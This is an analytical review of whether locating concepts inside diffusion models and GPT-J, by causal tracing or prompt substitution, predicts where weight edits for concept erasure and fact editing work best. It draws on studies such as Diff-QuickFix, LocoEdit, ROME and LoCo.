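### Whether the place stays the same

Prompt substitution gives fairly direct evidence of control, because the concept visibly changes when a few layers receive a different prompt. Whether the same layers control other concepts depends on the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, one pair of layers controlled both Van Gogh's and Monet's styles, but in DeepFloyd and PixArt-α the location differed between painters.

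*Finding DoRI* (2025) reports a less stable case. Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, and several methods try to stop this by finding the responsible weights and setting them to zero. The researchers found that such pruning did not remove the memorised pictures, at least not without lowering general image quality. They give three reasons to doubt that a memorised picture has one location:

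- The text vectors that trigger it are scattered widely.
- Different vectors that produce the same picture can cause quite different activations inside the model.
- Different pruning methods choose different weights for the same picture.

Adversarial fine-tuning, which doesn't assume a location, removed the pictures more robustly.

A single memorised photograph is much more specific than a painter's style, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests why the prompt "Starry night painting" could still produce Van Gogh's style after an edit to the name "Van Gogh", since a location found with one wording may not be the one that matters for another.

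### Facts in a language model

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps to edit it in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. They used 652 facts that the model already completed correctly, such as which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in.

For each fact, they first ran causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name, restored five neighbouring feedforward layers at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "Spain" came back:

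$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

They then edited the model to answer "Sweden" instead, using ROME, the method of Meng's team from which ReFACT takes its formula. They repeated the edit at nine different depths and scored each one by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

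Here $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90.

Tracing was a poor guide to editing. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how well it could be edited was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. ROME and a related method edit layers 4 to 9 with great success, although tracing places many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

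The researchers also tested how well the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both predicted the variation in rewrite scores. Inserting a false fact differs from what tracing does, so they added tasks closer to tracing. The table gives the percentage of variation explained.

| Task | Editing method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
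| Erase the true fact | ROME | 85.7 | 1.9 | 85.8 |
| Strengthen the true fact | ROME | 88.0 | 2.0 | 88.0 |
| Bring back the answer given to the noisy name | ROME | 29.4 | 1.7 | 31.0 |
| Force the true answer despite the noisy name | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4 | 10.0 | 66.6 |

Tracing added the most in the last task, which matches it most closely, but only 3.2 percentage points. It added almost nothing in the erasure task, which is the closest to removing a painter's style. The pattern also held for a second dataset, for another language model, GPT2-XL, and for a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it can't be explained simply by every layer holding a bit of every fact.

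Most of the variation behind the 94.7% must come from poor results at the last layer, because ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested depth. That leaves tracing little to predict. On a harder test, whether the new answer also appears for paraphrases of the prompt, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 points. Scores near the maximum therefore don't fully explain the weak link between tracing and editing.

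Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute, since each layer adds to a running total. If so, tracing finds where a fact travels through the network, which may not be the best place to change it. They still see some use in tracing, because it helped Meng's team identify the last subject token as the position to edit. They tested only short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters, and they warn against applying the conclusion more widely.

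Their experiment also tests something narrower than the paper's title suggests, namely whether tracing each fact separately works better than using one good layer for all facts. Image-editing methods mostly use one location for all styles, so the result doesn't show whether that location is a good one. The closest equivalent test in image models would use PixArt-α, where the important blocks vary between artists. An experimenter could edit Picasso's style at the blocks found for Picasso and at those found for Van Gogh, then do the same for Van Gogh's style.

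### One layer of the text encoder

Diff-QuickFix provides the best evidence in image models that location matters for weight edits. Basu, Zhao and colleagues applied it separately to each of the text encoder's twelve self-attention layers, including the first, which causal tracing had identified. They measured how well the pictures still matched the concept that the edit was meant to change, averaged over objects, styles and facts. The score fell only when they edited the first layer. After edits to the other layers, the model still drew Van Goghs and R2D2 much as before.

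This is the opposite of GPT-J, where almost any layer would do, perhaps because the two methods choose an edit's target differently. ROME uses gradient steps to find a target that produces the right final answer, so it can adapt to whichever layer it edits. Diff-QuickFix copies its target from another phrase. Deeper in the encoder, the vector at "Gogh" depends more on the preceding words, so an edit computed from the name alone fits a full prompt less well. Another method might therefore succeed at the eleven layers where Diff-QuickFix failed.

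ReFACT supports that reading. It edits a feedforward layer of the same encoder and searches for its target as ROME does. Layers of that type could not restore a concept in the tracing experiment, but ReFACT's edits still worked well. Tracing therefore found a good place for Diff-QuickFix to edit, but not the only one in the encoder that works.

Knowing the right location doesn't guarantee a good edit either. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has its causal state in the same first layer, and Basu, Zhao and colleagues show a few pictures in which editing that layer removed Van Gogh, Monet and R2D2. But when Basu, Rezaei and colleagues tried Diff-QuickFix on that model, they found failures, mainly when editing facts.

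### Two layers or all sixteen

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues write that LocoEdit, which edits the located layers, works better than updating every cross-attention layer. Their evidence is a set of example images for objects and facts, in which editing every layer gave the wrong result for some prompts. They give no scores for this comparison and no examples for style.

TIME and UCE show that editing every cross-attention layer can work, so the failures in the LocoEdit comparison might come from another detail of the edit, such as using only the last subject token while changing all 16 layers.

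In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the comparison also can't separate the effect of choosing the right layers from the effect of changing fewer weights, because it compares editing two particular layers with editing sixteen. Editing any two layers might do less harm than editing sixteen. To show that layers 8 and 9 are special for style, the researchers would have to apply the same edit to other pairs.

### What the studies compared

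Hase and colleagues point out that many studies check a location by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This can't show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, that the location is necessary, or that it is the best one. The table shows how the main studies chose a location, how they judged the result, and what they compared it with.

| Study | Chose the place by | Judged the result by | Compared with |
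|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP score, with a threshold from human ratings | CLIP score | Eleven other self-attention layers |
| LocoEdit | CLIP score | CLIP score | All layers, in example pictures |
| LocoEdit in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX | Drop in CLIP score | A vision-language model and others | Other editing methods |
| LoCo | Contribution of the concept's tokens | Nudity detections, FID and CLIP score | Random and bottom-ranked places, for prompt swaps |
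| Hase and colleagues | Probability of the true answer | Probability of the new answer, paraphrases, neighbouring subjects | Other depths |

A ruined picture can lower the CLIP score both when researchers choose the layers and when they judge the edit, so agreement between the two steps proves little. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also took the prompts for locating and for editing from the same collection, so the layers may suit those prompts better than others. Choosing layers by averaging over many prompts reduces this risk.

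Neither of the two studies by Basu's group compares its location with random sets of layers of the same size or shows how much the effect of an edit varies between starting noises. Only the Diff-QuickFix study tries paraphrases, and it shows them only in example pictures.

Researchers have compared chosen locations with random ones for changes made while the model is generating. Steering the best layers of SDXL towards Obama worked much better than steering random ones, and Jiang and colleagues found the same for swapping the prompt at LoCo's top 5% of places. There is less evidence for changes to the weights. Zaleska and colleagues fine-tuned the cross-attention layers that prompt substitution had ranked highest. This improved the gender balance only slightly more than fine-tuning random cross-attention layers, and neither set came close to an even split.

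### A stronger edit or a cleaner one

One edit can be better than another because it removes more of Van Gogh's style, or because it removes the same amount and does less damage to Monet's. The eleven layers where editing failed in Diff-QuickFix are evidence about how much an edit removes, but not about damage, because those edits left the pictures almost unchanged.

The best figures on damage come from 320 ordinary prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the unedited model had a CLIP score of 30.04:

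| Method | After editing a style | After editing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

LocoEdit did almost no harm when it removed a style, but it did nearly as much harm as Diff-QuickFix when it removed objects, and it removed them slightly less completely. Diff-QuickFix also edits a different network, so comparing the two methods doesn't show how much LocoEdit's choice of layers matters. Editing all the cross-attention layers with LocoEdit's formula would show this.

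In GPT-J, the choice of layer explained only 1.1% of the variation in how far ROME's edits disturbed similar subjects, and adding tracing results raised this to 1.5%. Depth did affect another kind of damage, in which editing one property of a subject changes others. For example, an edit that moves an island to a new country can make it resemble a university campus. Later layers generally did better on a measure of this damage, while the other scores favoured earlier ones, so the best layer depends on what the editor most wants to protect.

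*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) found a similar conflict in a text encoder. The method always updates the encoder's first block, but the researchers varied the target layer, whose output the training tries to change. Targeting the first three blocks removed the concept more strongly but did substantially more damage to other concepts. Targeting the last three gave a better balance, especially when the target was the output matrix of the final layer. Every run edited the same block, so the experiment doesn't test where to edit, but it shows that the choice of target layer can matter.

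Comparing damage fairly requires edits of equal strength. Suppose an editor gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Edit | Van Gogh's style removed | Monet's style still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two located layers | 70% | 85% |
| All 16 layers | 90% | 70% |
| All 16 layers, moved only part of the way to the new weights | 70% | 88% |

The third row shows that, at equal strength, the edit to all layers does slightly less damage than the located edit. The located edit looks more precise in the first two rows only because the edit to all layers was stronger there. Researchers could produce such a curve for each location by mixing the old and new weights in different proportions, but the comparisons of located and other layers described here give only one setting for each.

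Knowing the location has a clearer benefit when an edit requires training. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* reports that less than 1% of a model's parameters, all in attention layers, influence the text that appears in an image. It also reports that fine-tuning only those layers improved the lettering while preserving the quality and diversity of the images. Jiang and colleagues report that restricting training to LoCo's locations reduced memory use by 38.5% and training time by 82.9%.

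### Searching with the edit itself

A closed-form edit takes about a second or less, so locating the concept first saves no training time. An editor could apply LocoEdit in each window, instead of substituting a prompt there as LocoGen does, and generate the same number of pictures. This would take nearly the same amount of computation and would measure how well the edit works in each window. Locating first saves effort only if it takes much less computation than trying the edits, as with the attention-based ranking of PixArt-α's blocks.

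Some newer methods choose where to edit by a criterion closer to the goal of editing. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes RAZOR, which ranks the modules of a text encoder using gradients from two sets of concepts, those to forget and those to keep. Unlike causal tracing or prompt substitution, this ranking can account from the start for damage to the concepts that should be kept. The paper also lists methods that act on individual weights in feedforward layers, neurons in cross-attention values, transformer blocks or selected denoising steps. This variety suggests that no single place is necessary for removing a concept, though it doesn't show that all of them work equally well.

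Hase and colleagues' GPT-J test would be easy to repeat in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only 15 pairs of neighbouring cross-attention layers. A researcher would edit each pair separately for each of 50 artists, making 750 edits, and also measure how much prompt substitution in each pair weakens the artist's style. A classifier not used to choose the layers would then score pictures generated after each edit from several starting noises, paraphrased prompts, and prompts for similar artists. If substitution predicts which pair gives the best edit for each artist, localization can guide editing. If layers 8 and 9 are the best pair for nearly every artist, one search per model is enough. If most pairs work about equally well at the same edit strength, the search is unnecessary.
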